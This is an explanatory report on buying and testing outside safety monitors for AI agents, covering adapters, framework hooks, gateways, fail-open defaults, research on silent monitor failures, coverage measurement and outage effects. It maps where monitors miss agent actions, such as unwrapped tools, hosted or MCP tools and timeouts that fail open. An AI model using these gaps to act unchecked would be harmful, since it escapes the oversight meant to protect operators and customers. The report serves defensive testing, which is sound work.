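# Third-party safety monitoring for AI agents: dependency, vendor lock-in and trust in closed services

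## How an outside safety monitor attaches to an agent

Third-party safety monitoring means buying an outside product that checks and records what a company's AI agents do. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or refunding a customer. The monitor works somewhere between the model and those actions, and its position determines whether it can stop an action or only report it. The buyer depends on the vendor's code, uptime, data handling and judgement about what is dangerous.

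Companies now have more to check. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that "action" tools, such as those that edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also think nobody has yet built mature infrastructure for watching agents in real time.

### Models, tools and frameworks

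OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. The model only produces output. A tool is functionality that the developer describes to the model with a name and a list of arguments. One example in OpenAI's *Function calling* is issuing a refund for a lost order. A tool call is a request in the model's output to use a tool.

In OpenAI's account, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, and runs the code itself, rather than the model running it. The application then sends back the result and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* adds that the application inspects and validates the tool call before running anything. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to act after the tool call arrives and before the code runs.

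Most developers do not write this loop themselves. They use an agent framework, a software library that supplies it, such as LangChain, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit). Some people reserve "framework" for the higher-level libraries and call the rest runtimes or harnesses, but Chase (2025), who runs LangChain, acknowledges in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* that the terms overlap. Here "framework" covers all of them.

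This report uses an invented company as its example throughout. The company has a refund agent built on LangChain and a support agent built on the OpenAI Agents SDK, because two teams built them at different times. One outside product monitors both agents. It is hosted, meaning that the vendor runs it on its own machines, and closed, meaning that the company cannot inspect its rules, models or thresholds. Together, the agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a month, an average of about 23 a minute.

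### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The refund agent's model responds by calling the `issue_refund` tool with an order number and an amount of $180.

1. LangChain finds the tool call in the model's output and prepares to run the function.
2. The adapter catches the call. An adapter is code, usually the vendor's, that sits inside the company's own application and translates one framework's events into the form the monitor expects. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, describe an open-source monitor for coding agents in which each adapter produces the same kind of event: an event identifier, a session identifier, the tool's name and a payload. Details peculiar to one framework go into a separate field.
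3. The adapter sends the event to the monitor and waits. The order number and the amount go with it, and perhaps some of the conversation, so customer data leaves the company at this step.
4. The monitor checks the event. AgentGuard, an access-control system from Fudan University, has three means of doing this: fixed rules, a second language model, and a person. As Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, explain, a rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's arguments, the target address or the history of the session. ClawSentry runs cheap fixed rules on everything and passes only the unclear cases upwards; reviews by a model came to 13.8% of the volume that the rules handled.
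5. A verdict comes back. AgentGuard's are allow, deny, or send for review. *ClawSentry* has allow, block and defer. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also return corrective feedback, for instance that a required argument is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, and if it uses up its retries the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person.
6. The adapter turns the verdict into an action. On "allow", the function runs and the customer gets $180. On "block", the function does not run and the agent receives a refusal.
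7. The monitor writes a record.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong because frameworks differ in what counts as a refusal. On the OpenAI Agents SDK, according to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the vendor's Python adapter has to return the refusal as rejected content. If it raises an error instead, the error either halts the whole run or is silently caught by a default error handler. Arcjet's adapter for CrewAI, by contrast, has to raise a specific error, `HookAborted`. CrewAI suppresses any other kind and runs the tool anyway, according to Arcjet's *Which runtime security tools integrate with LangChain or AutoGPT?* So even when the vendor's server returns the correct verdict, the refund can still be paid if the adapter expresses that verdict in the wrong way.

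The same goes for the translation in step 2. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) defines a runtime monitor as any component that observes the framework's state and can affect a safety-relevant decision, and notes that it reads "a framework representation, not the world directly". Suppose a new release of the framework moves the refund amount to a field that the adapter does not read. The monitor then returns a verdict on the refund without seeing the amount, and nothing crashes. Liao reproduced failures of this kind in real projects.

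The process produces two kinds of record. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in one agent run. Its contents include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and final responses (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent Traces to Trust*). A decision record is narrower and states what information the monitor received, what it decided, and under which rule and version. If a customer disputes the refund six months later, the trace can show that the agent paid $180, but the company needs the decision record to explain why the check allowed it. In a hosted product, the vendor usually holds that record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the systems they surveyed seldom report protecting traces against tampering, which matters more when the party holding the record is the one whose performance is in question.

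Sometimes the monitor returns no verdict. The system can then let the action proceed, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. If the refund agent's system fails closed, customers wait for their money, while if it fails open, refunds go out unchecked until the monitor responds again.

Buyers can easily get a monitor that fails open without having chosen one. According to Arcjet's *Agent framework security*, which compares the vendor's own adapters, the framework wrappers block by default when the check cannot finish, but a direct call to the checking function lets the action through and sets a flag. A developer who looks only for the word "DENY" will therefore let unchecked actions through. Guardrails from UiPath, which sells automation software, can fail open even without a server outage. According to UiPath's *Out-of-the-box guardrails*, if a customer has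 configured guardrails and the licence entitlement for them later lapses, the agents skip the guardrails and keep running.

Official advice on handling failures differs. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed when a review times out. LangChain's *Custom middleware*, which covers add-on code in general, tells developers not to let its errors crash the agent. That is sensible for a logging add-on, but if a developer applies it to a safety check by catching the error and letting the agent continue, the check fails open.

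### Four ways to attach

| Way to attach | Where the check happens | Can it stop a call? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping the tool's function | Just before the tool's real code | Yes | Tools that nobody wrapped |
| Framework hook | In the framework's loop | Yes, if the framework waits for the answer | Tools that run by a route without the hook |
| Gateway | On the network | Yes | Actions that do not pass through the gateway |
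| Exporting traces | Beside the run or after it | No | Steps that the application does not log |

The developer wraps a function such as `issue_refund` by giving the agent a replacement that calls the original only if the monitor approves. Arcjet's wrapper for LangChain in Python works this way. It takes the user's identity from the server's configuration and never from the model's text, because a model that could fill in the identity could also choose which policy applied to it. Wrapping is precise, but developers have to remember to do it. If a developer adds a `send_voucher` tool and forgets the wrapper, vouchers go out unchecked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a research system that reduces this risk by wrapping the framework's own dispatch function, the single point from which LangChain and two other frameworks start their tools.

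A hook is a point where the framework lets outside code run. LangChain's `wrap_tool_call` hook receives each tool call together with a handler that runs the tool, and the hook's code can block the call by not calling the handler. LangChain also has hooks before and after each request to the model, which NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library uses. If a model's response breaks a rule, the library replaces it with a policy message that contains no tool calls, which ends the agent's loop (NVIDIA, *Agent middleware*).

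Hooks cover only the actions that the framework's designers chose to include. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, tool guardrails cover function tools, which developers write themselves. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. The SDK's checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain. By default, they run at the same time as the model, so a tool may already have acted by the time a check flags the input.

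One monitor therefore does not protect the company's two agents equally. Arcjet's LangChain middleware for Python, for example, blocks only the tools that the developer names in a policy and lets the others through. On the OpenAI Agents SDK, Arcjet cannot block hosted tools, handoffs between agents, or tools reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers. Arcjet tells customers who rely on those paths to plan a separate control. The vendor's dashboard may well show a single policy for both agents, so a manager could reasonably assume that both have the same coverage.

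A gateway works independently of the agent's framework. It is a server that the agent's traffic passes through, and the developer mainly has to change the address that the agent contacts. Traefik, a maker of network software, sells one gateway for requests to models and another for tool calls over MCP, which checks the parameters of each call. Traefik's *The Agent Framework Wars Are Over. Everyone Won. That's the Problem* (2026) points out that requests from LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK look alike at the gateway. The gateway blocks a call by not forwarding it. But if `issue_refund` is an ordinary function inside the company's application that contacts the payment processor directly, the tool call doesn't pass through the MCP gateway. FORGE addresses this by also intercepting the common Python libraries for web requests. A company could also forbid outbound connections except through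 the gateway, but that means changing its network and getting other people's consent.

The remaining method is to export traces. The application sends the monitor a copy of each step, and the monitor analyses it without delaying the agent. Some of these feeds look like hooks. The OpenAI Agents SDK emits events when a tool starts and ends, but Arcjet classes both as observe-only, along with LangChain's callbacks. Exporting traces cannot recover the $180, but it can help stop later refunds in a series. ClawSentry, for example, uses findings from completed actions in later verdicts, and the operator can halt the session. If the vendor has an outage, the company loses some records but its agents keep running.

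### Whether the code is open, and who runs it

People often say "open" when they mean "runs on our own machines". These are separate questions. Open code lets a customer read how the monitor reaches a verdict. Self-hosting, which means running the monitor on machines that the customer controls, decides where the data goes and whose outage matters. All four combinations are on the market:

- Open code, self-hosted: NeMo Guardrails, which the customer installs as a Python package and runs inside its own application.
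- Open code, run by a vendor: Langfuse Cloud. Langfuse publishes the core of its tracing software and also sells it as a hosted service.
- Closed code, self-hosted: LangSmith, LangChain's commercial tracing product, which large customers can install on their own servers.
- Closed code, run by a vendor: Velatir, whose customers install a small LangChain package and set their policies in Velatir's dashboard, while Velatir's policy engine does the checking.

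Langfuse and LangSmith mainly record and evaluate runs, so they belong with exported traces and are not like-for-like rivals of the other two.

Mixed cases cause confusion. A customer of an open product in the vendor's cloud can read the published code but must trust that the vendor runs that version. A customer that runs a closed product on its own servers keeps its data there but still cannot find out why the monitor blocked a refund. A single product can also be split between the customer's systems and the vendor's. Arcjet's detector for sensitive information runs inside the customer's process and keeps the raw text there, while the customer's security team manages policy from Arcjet's console. An open monitor may also depend on a closed model. ClawSentry's code is public, but Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the reviewer in their main tests, so part of the judgement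 came from a system that no ClawSentry user can inspect.

### Why companies buy one

The best-supported reason to place a monitor outside an agent's framework is that the framework's built-in checks work only inside it. Developers set up LangChain's personal data detection and human approval step through its middleware, and OpenAI's tool guardrails attach to tools in its own SDK. A company that uses both frameworks has to write a rule such as a refund limit twice, keep the two versions in step and search two sets of logs after an incident. Sudeep Goswami, Traefik's chief executive, expects most large companies to stay in this position because different teams choose different frameworks and moving costs too much. His forecast should be treated with some caution, since he sells a gateway that benefits if he is right. The narrower claim that built-in checks stay within their framework follows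 from the frameworks' own documentation.

Vendors can also claim wider experience. A company with two agents learns only from attacks on those two, while a specialist with hundreds of customers might find a new prompt injection (instructions to the agent hidden in an email or a web page) at one of them and block it for the rest the same day. This is plausible, and spam filtering has worked that way for years, but the case for agent monitors rests more on that analogy than on published measurements. The vendor also has to study its customers' traffic to learn from it, and a careful customer may want that traffic deleted.

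An outside monitor can also separate the safety check from the team that built the agent. The team behind a refund agent is responsible for how quickly customers get their money, so it will be tempted to loosen a check that keeps slowing refunds. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends giving the proposed action to a separate policy component or reviewer, with only the context needed to judge it. Wang and colleagues also want the reviewing model to be external and read-only, because a model good enough to audit an agent is a valuable target for an attacker. Arcjet provides some of this separation by letting a security team change a tool's policy from the console. The separation is incomplete because the adapter is still part of the application, and whoever maintains the application can usually remove it.

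None of this requires a purchase. OpenAI's *Agentic governance cookbook* builds a central policy as a package that a company's teams can install in their agents, and AgentGuard is free under a permissive licence, with adapters for both LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. A company could also put the limit in the tool itself, so that `issue_refund` rejects anything over $200. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such constraints matter but argue that they only cover failures somebody predicted. A $200 cap, for example, would not stop fifty $180 refunds to the same address. In-house software could catch that pattern too, if the company has engineers to write the rule and repair the adapters whenever a framework changes. Arcjet maintains adapters for 15 frameworks, and that upkeep is probably a large part of what many buyers are paying for.

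## Software tests of what a monitor sees and stops

An adapter can fail while the agent keeps answering customers and the vendor's dashboard keeps showing activity. The only sign of trouble may be a refund that the monitor should have stopped. Two studies test for this kind of failure. Liao examined cases in which software lost safety information on its way to a decision. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured which of an agent's actions reach a monitor. Both studies relied on access to the software's code, so a company with a closed monitor can repeat only part of them.

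### Sending a marker through two versions

Liao started from public bug fixes in open-source projects, where anyone can download the versions just before and just after a fix and run them side by side. For each promising fix, Liao wrote a small test that sends a known marker through both versions, such as the name of a forbidden tool, a fake password or a snippet of vulnerable code. The marker doesn't have to be a clever attack, because the monitor already has a rule that should catch it.

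The test result depends on where the tester puts the marker. Liao put it only in the part of the data that the repair had changed. In the earlier example, where a refund amount moves to a new field, the monitor misses a marker written only into the new field. If the tester also writes the marker into the old field, the monitor catches it, and the tester wrongly concludes that the monitor works.

The test then checks separately whether the marker reached the monitor and whether the right action followed, such as a block. Liao calls this a "canary contract", but "marker test" is plainer.

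Liao counted a failure as confirmed only if it met six conditions. Liao had to identify both versions and find evidence that the developers meant the monitor to cover this case or an equivalent one. The marker had to be the same every time and appear only on the changed part. The older version had to run its monitor, which had to miss the marker or fail to act on it, and the newer version had to fix that same fault. Liao excluded crashes and cases where the older version failed closed, so the collection contains only silent failures.

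Eighteen cases met the conditions. They come from 11 project groups, with code in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. Fourteen of them affected an enforcement point, a place where the software blocks, changes or interrupts something:

- In five, the older version let through content that the newer version blocks or rewrites.
- In three, it carried on past a point where it should have stopped or changed course, for example to wait for a person.
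- In six, a hook, a limit or a policy update had no effect.

The other four cases affected only the evidence available to a later evaluation or a monitoring channel.

The evidence for the 14 varies in strength. Liao observed the software's own final action in seven, tested as far as the configured enforcement point in six, and used an artificial component in place of the real recipient in one.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed these failures. Liao ran functional checks on five of the cases, and they passed. In two of the five, a test of only whether the monitor received the marker would also have passed, because the fault occurred after that point. One of those two was in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library.

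### How a match failed to block anything

NeMo Guardrails can search a model's output for a text pattern, such as the format of a card number or an internal password. Liao sent it an output that contained a matching marker. The detector returned `is_match` as true, but the library allowed the output anyway.

The fault lay in how the library converted each detector's result into "block" or "allow". It used a small function for this, called an output mapping, but the pattern detector had none in the older version. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* describes the default rules the library applied instead. For a true-or-false result, "true" meant allowed. The library blocked numbers below 0.5 and allowed any other type of result.

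The pattern detector returned a small record containing the `is_match` flag, the text and a list of matches. Because this record was neither a true/false value nor a number, it fell into the last group and the output went through. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the repaired version gives the detector its own mapping, which returns "blocked" when there is a match. Liao sent the same marker again and the library blocked it.

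A simpler detector that returned a plain "true" for "forbidden text found" would have failed more visibly. The library would have allowed the forbidden text and blocked everything else, so a developer would have noticed within minutes. The actual fault did not affect harmless outputs, which are nearly all of them.

NVIDIA has since removed this mechanism. According to its *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0, each check can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform, and the library no longer infers the decision from the type of the result. The same release fixed two similar faults. The library had treated an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a successful check, and its server could return a pass when the requested checks could not run.

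These changes make the library safer but break existing code. A customer who wrote a custom check with an output mapping gets an error after the upgrade and has to rewrite the check. The rewritten check is new code at the point where the old fault occurred, so it needs its own marker test.

### Four places where the connection breaks

Liao sorted the 18 cases into four families, according to the first link that broke between the evidence and the decision.

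The five carrier failures happened because the information had moved to a part of the data that the monitor did not use. One occurred in Invariant, a policy analyser made by a company that the security firm Snyk has bought. The analyser found a forbidden tool call nested inside a message, but the software had attached the "still pending" label only to the outer message, so the analyser discarded the violation as though the call were not pending.

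There were also five adapter failures, in which the monitor reached the right result but nothing acted on it. The NeMo case is one of them. Liao uses "adapter" to mean any code that connects a result to an action, including code inside the monitor.

An authority failure can occur when a framework describes one event in two ways and the monitor relies on the wrong description. A message from the refund agent might contain the harmless text "I'm looking into your order" and a structured tool call for a $5,000 refund. If the monitor checks only the text, it approves a refund it never examined. Liao found four failures of this type. A test can detect them only if the two descriptions disagree.

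The four surface failures involved kinds of input or output that the monitor did not yet cover. For example, a framework that handled only text might start to accept images. If it adds the image to the request after the monitor has inspected the text, a customer can send a photograph of a letter and the monitor will not check what the letter says. This leaves the buyer exposed whether or not the monitor counts as broken, which is debatable because it still does everything it did before. Liao therefore classes the surface cases as gaps in coverage of something new.

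### How common these failures are

Liao looked for repairs that seemed relevant and kept those that were practical to reproduce, so the 18 cases do not give a failure rate, and Liao does not claim they do. Four of the cases come from LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that has separately suffered a security compromise. LiteLLM may account for this many only because its repairs were easy to find.

The controls give a rough idea of how common these failures are. Liao reviewed 55 randomly chosen pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that had been accepted, and confirmed no failures. With a sample this small, the true share could still be as high as about 5%. Liao then screened 300 recent pull requests using rules fixed in advance. Search terms picked out 27. Liao excluded 23 of them, confirmed one further case and had not finished reproducing the other three.

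Repairs of this type seem to be a small share of all changes to the projects. But a busy framework changes often, so even a small share could amount to many repairs. The count also covers only faults that somebody noticed and fixed, so it would leave out a field that a monitor had missed for a year without anyone noticing.

None of the 18 cases includes an earlier version that worked, so Liao can show that a version failed and the next one did not, but not that an update caused the failure. The pattern detector in NeMo Guardrails may never have blocked anything before the repair. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for an earlier version list both the detector and the library's LangChain middleware as new features. A company that tests only after updates could therefore miss a fault that was present when it installed the product.

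*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classified 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. More than half caused a crash or an error message. In 14 cases (3.4%) the framework silently ignored a user's setting, and in 12 (2.9%) it produced an incomplete or incorrect trace. These bugs were not specifically about safety. One of the ignored settings was the number of graphics processors to use, but a framework could presumably ignore a safety setting in the same way.

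Zhang and colleagues found that only 17 of the 54 fixes (31%) to the infrastructure layer, the part of a framework that includes monitoring, came with a test that would catch the bug if it returned. The figure for all 409 bugs was 44%.

*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) reports that bugs in five frameworks cluster where components exchange data, such as in configuration, parsing and serialization (converting data into a form that software can store or send). Adapters consist almost entirely of this kind of code, so they are a likely place for faults, although neither study measured them.

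A shared data format only partly solves the problem. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for telemetry (the operating data that software sends to a monitoring system), names the data fields but relies on each framework to fill them in. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that even when agents on different frameworks all use OpenTelemetry, the frameworks differ in which signals they pass on, alter or suppress. LangGraph, for example, could fail to record how much text a model had processed, depending on the model provider and how the application called the model.

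### Checking a monitor's records against the operating system

Liao's tests follow a marker along a route that leads to the monitor. Toyoda and colleagues wanted to know how many of an agent's actions take such a route. This cannot be determined from a monitor's own log, because the log contains only what the monitor received.

The application's trace has a similar weakness. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), a trace may omit a tool that nobody set up for tracing, or show that the agent announced an action without showing that the action happened. A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can provide separate evidence. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so the sensor can record these events whether or not the application logs them.

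The guardscope method has two stages. In the first, static stage, Toyoda and colleagues read a monitor's source code and predict which of 15 kinds of agent action it can check. In the second, they run the monitor with a real agent framework and carry out a fixed set of 15 test actions. The software replays the same actions each time without a language model, so a difference between two runs cannot come from a model making a different choice.

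A kernel sensor records what happened, and the software checks the monitor's decision records against the sensor's record. An action counts as "checked" if the monitor made a decision about it, "bypassed" if it took effect without one, and "prevented" if something other than the monitor's policy stopped it, such as a block on outbound network connections. If the monitor recorded that it denied an action but the sensor shows that the action happened, the result is a failed denial.

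Each run begins with an action that the monitor must refuse. The test continues only after the refusal has taken effect and appeared in the log. Otherwise, actions missed while the monitor was still starting up would look like gaps in its coverage.

Toyoda and colleagues compared eight placements. The counts below come from their analysis of each design and leave out results that depend on how a company sets up its system.

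| Placement | Kinds of action it can check, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway | 1 | Full contents of the requests that pass through it |
| Gateway, with other outbound connections blocked | 1 | The same |
| As above, with every tool server behind the gateway | 3 | The same |
| The framework's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
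| The framework's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A kernel monitor has the widest coverage but the least information about each action. In the refund example, a monitor in the framework can see a call to `issue_refund` for $180 on a particular order, so it can enforce a $200 limit. A kernel monitor sees only that a process connected to the payment company's address. It cannot distinguish a refund from a routine query, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. However, it can show that a connection occurred when the framework monitor has no recorded decision.

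A second monitor does not necessarily widen coverage. Adding a gateway to the framework's permission system leaves the count at five, because the gateway provides more information about actions that the permission system already covers. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a monitor that understands tool calls with one in the kernel.

Their figure of 13 for the kernel is an upper limit. ActPlane, the one product they tested that enforces rules in the kernel, checked 7 of the 15 test actions, because it attaches to only some of the points in the kernel where a monitor could attach. It allowed six of those seven and stopped one. The other eight took effect without a check.

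The figures 13 out of 15 and 7 out of 15 are not directly comparable, because the first is a count of kinds of action and the second is a count of individual test actions. The test actions covered only four of the 15 kinds, and according to the design analysis, a kernel monitor could check all four. A kernel monitor could therefore have checked all 15 test actions, and ActPlane checked 7, slightly less than half.

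This is one version of one product, and it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues report trying. Still, a buyer who hears that a product has "kernel-level coverage" learns where it runs but not how much it checks.

Toyoda and colleagues ran the basic gateway placement with two agent frameworks and got identical counts. Coverage through adapters depends much more on the framework, and even on the programming language. Arcjet's LangChain middleware for JavaScript checks every tool call the model makes, while the Python version covers only the tools that a policy names. A team that rewrote its agent in the other language would therefore get different coverage, even with the same framework, vendor and policy.

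In the guardscope results, "checked" means only that an action passed a point where the monitor could make a decision. A monitor that approved everything would score as well as a good one, so the accuracy of its verdicts needs a different kind of test. The results for 11 of the 15 kinds of action rest on analysis alone. The researchers developed the list of kinds in discussions with two AI models, and another team might have divided the same actions into 10 or 20 kinds, which would change every fraction in the table. Toyoda and colleagues, like Liao, did not measure how often monitors fail in actual use.

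### What a customer can test on a closed service

Liao's method of finding failures does not work on the hosted part of a closed monitor. A customer cannot download last month's version of the vendor's server, and the vendor does not have to publish its repairs. Liao drew all 18 cases from public repairs, so the absence of closed services is no evidence that they fail less often. The static stage of guardscope also needs source code. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) faced a similar barrier. It tested the pause and cancel controls of agent frameworks but left out closed hosted platforms because they gave no access to the running software.

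The run-time half is still possible because the customer controls the machine that runs the agent. The customer can send a marker, see whether the action happened and compare that with the vendor's log. Guardscope can work with a product's own log format if a small piece of code translates it, as Toyoda and colleagues demonstrated on agentgateway, an open-source gateway. They suggest that developers of monitors publish coverage results from such tests. A buyer could reasonably ask a closed vendor for these results before signing a contract.

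To run a marker test, the customer needs a way to set a rule that matches the marker and a record of what the monitor received. Some closed services provide both, including Bedrock Guardrails, a hosted checking service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *GuardrailRegex*, the customer can set the service to block content that matches a pattern, or to take no action and report the match in its trace. A customer can use the report-only setting to find out whether the marker arrives, then switch to blocking and send it again.

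If the vendor's records leave out the tool's arguments, the test is less informative. If the monitor blocks the action only when the marker is present, the customer still knows that the monitor received the marker. But if the action goes ahead, the customer can't tell whether the adapter dropped the marker or the vendor's server ignored it, and has to ask the vendor.

It also matters which part of the system a test exercises. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a quick test that uses only the built-in detectors and makes no calls to a language model. It shows whether the detectors work, but it involves no agent and therefore no adapter. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that the guardrails on a model do not check the data an agent exchanges with its tools, and that developers have to add hooks for that.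 A customer could send a marker straight to the service and see it correctly blocked, even if the agent's tool calls never go there.

The adapter is the part the customer can test most thoroughly. It runs inside the customer's application, has a version number and often comes as a package whose code the customer can read, even if the vendor's server is closed. Some mistakes are basic, such as using the wrong helper function. Arcjet warns that its helpers have different names on different frameworks, and that a team copying one from an old project into a new one can end up with a check that never runs.

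### A marker test for the refund and support agents

The example company could build its test as follows.

1. In the vendor's console, it adds a rule to block any tool call with the order number `MARKER-7319`. No real order has this number.
2. It connects a copy of each agent to a test account at the payment company, so that a failed block costs nothing.
3. It replaces the language model with a few lines of code that always return the same tool call. LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK then process the call as they would process one from a real model.
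4. It sends an ordinary $20 refund, which should go through. If the monitor is unreachable and the adapter fails closed, every call will fail, and the marker test on its own would look like a success.
5. It sends the same refund with the marker as the order number, and nowhere else.
6. It looks up the vendor's decision record and checks the test account for a refund.

The last step should look at whether money moved in the payment account, since this works the same way for every framework, while error messages differ. On LangChain in Python, Arcjet's adapter raises one type of error for a refusal and another when the check could not finish. With CrewAI, it raises the same error for both. In the JavaScript version of the OpenAI Agents SDK, a refusal arrives as ordinary tool output with no error.

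Together, the vendor's record and the payment account usually indicate where the fault is.

| Vendor's decision record | Refund in the test account? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marker present, verdict "block" | No | The check works |
| Marker present, verdict "block" | Yes | The adapter did not turn the verdict into a refusal |
| Marker present, verdict "allow" | Yes | The vendor's rule did not match, or the match did not lead to a block |
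| Marker missing | Yes | The adapter did not pass on the order number |
| No record | Yes | The call never reached the monitor, or the check failed open |
| No record | No | The check did not finish and the adapter failed closed, or the tool is broken |

The company then repeats the test separately for each of the other fields its rules depend on, such as the amount and the customer's identity. It should also add a case in which the agent's text and its tool call give different amounts, and a case for each new type of input it enables, such as images.

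By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK checks the customer's message while the model runs, so a tool may run before the check raises its flag. The support agent's test should also record whether this happens. If it does, the developer can change a setting (`runInParallel` in the JavaScript version) so that the check finishes before the model starts.

If the vendor's adapter does not cover a tool, a marker sent through that tool will never produce a record. The company should list such tools as known gaps. A tool whose marker was recorded last week but not today is a more urgent problem.

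Suppose the two agents have ten tools between them that can change something, and the company sends one harmless call and three markers through each, for a total of 40 calls. Even daily runs would add about 1,200 calls a month to the million the agents already make, or 0.12%.

The company should run the test on the day it installs the monitor and again before it adopts any new version of a framework or adapter. If the test fails on a new version, the company can stay on the old one. A daily run is also worthwhile because the vendor may change a rule or model on its own server without notice, and the company cannot keep using the old version. If a daily run fails for that reason, the company can only report the failure and wait for the vendor to fix it. Until then, it can switch off `issue_refund` or send each refund to a member of staff, and it should decide which in advance.

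## Outage records and the effect of a monitor that does not answer

A company can often repair a faulty adapter itself, but when the vendor's server is down, the company can only wait. If the monitor must approve each tool call, the agent can't act during the outage either.

Suppose, for illustration, that the example company's agents and its hosted monitor are each available 99.9% of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so each is down for about 43 of them. If they fail independently, both are up for 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the month. If the system fails closed, the agents can't act for about 86 minutes instead of 43. In the extra 43 minutes, they can still talk to customers but can't look up an order or pay a refund.

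If the system fails open, the agents' downtime stays at 43 minutes, but the monitor does not check about 1,000 of the 1,000,000 calls a month (0.1%).

Both results assume that the vendor's 99.9% covers everything the monitor needs. If every check also depends on another company's language model that the vendor's figure leaves out, this third service, also at 99.9%, raises the fail-closed downtime to about 130 minutes.

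### Sharing a cloud region

Many companies rent their servers from the same few cloud providers, so the agent and the monitor may run in the same region (a group of data centres in one area). If they do, some of their downtime will coincide.

| Share of each one's downtime that coincides | Downtime, failing closed | Downtime, failing open | Unchecked calls, failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (independent failures) | 86 minutes | 43 minutes | 1,000 |
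| Half | 65 minutes | 43 minutes | 500 |
| All | 43 minutes | 43 minutes | 0 |

Running a monitor in the same region as the agent can help, because an outage that stops both leaves no calls to check, but two services in one region don't always fail together. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in Northern Virginia in October 2025, when a fault in automation deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, but servers that were already running stayed healthy. An agent on one of those servers could have kept working while a monitor that read its rules from DynamoDB stopped answering.

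Running a monitor in a different region from the agent doesn't guarantee that the two will fail independently. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on an interface in Northern Virginia. AWS's report on the outage covers only its own services, so it does not show whether any agent monitor failed this way.

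The monthly average also doesn't show how long a single outage can last. The DynamoDB failure took 172 minutes, about as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows in four months. At 23 calls a minute, a monitor that failed open for that long would let about 4,000 calls through unchecked. If 20,000 of the company's monthly calls are refunds averaging $180, about 80 of them, worth roughly $14,000, would fall within the outage. Most would be legitimate, but a fraudster who noticed the gap could request far more than usual. Failing closed would instead make those 80 customers wait up to three hours.

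### The delay from a working monitor

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, timed the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a system that checks tool calls against fixed rules. Over 1,000 requests to the hosted version, the median check took 53 milliseconds. If an agent makes 20 tool calls one after another, the checks add about one second (20 × 53 milliseconds).

Uchibeke founded the company that runs OAP. The 53 ms counts only processing on the server. If each round trip over the network took another 30 ms, the total for 20 calls would be about 1.7 seconds. Running the check on the customer's machine was slower, with a median of 174 ms, or about 3.5 seconds for 20 calls. Uchibeke attributes this to Python subprocess overhead, which better engineering could probably reduce. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median of 12.4 ms for its own prototype, though on a different task.

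Checking with a second language model usually takes longer than checking with fixed rules. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails* gives a window of 50 to 200 ms for a production guardrail and recommends running the fastest checks first. Twenty checks of 200 ms each, run one after another, take four seconds.

A developer can limit the delay by setting a short deadline, but that produces more missing verdicts. In Uchibeke's main test, 1% of checks took longer than 76 ms. If slow checks occur independently, a 76 ms deadline would leave about 18% of 20-call runs missing at least one verdict. The failure rule would then apply on ordinary days as well as during outages.

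### What happens after a timeout

The monitor's vendor doesn't always choose the failure rule. Documentation from Microsoft, Arcjet and Uchibeke gives these defaults:

| Setup | If no verdict arrives | Where the default comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio with an outside monitor | The tool runs after one second | The agent platform |
| Arcjet's hooks in Claude Code or GitHub Copilot | The action goes ahead | The coding agent |
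| Arcjet's hooks in Cursor, Codex or Muse Code | The action stops | Arcjet's command wrapper |
| OAP | The action stops | OAP's specification |

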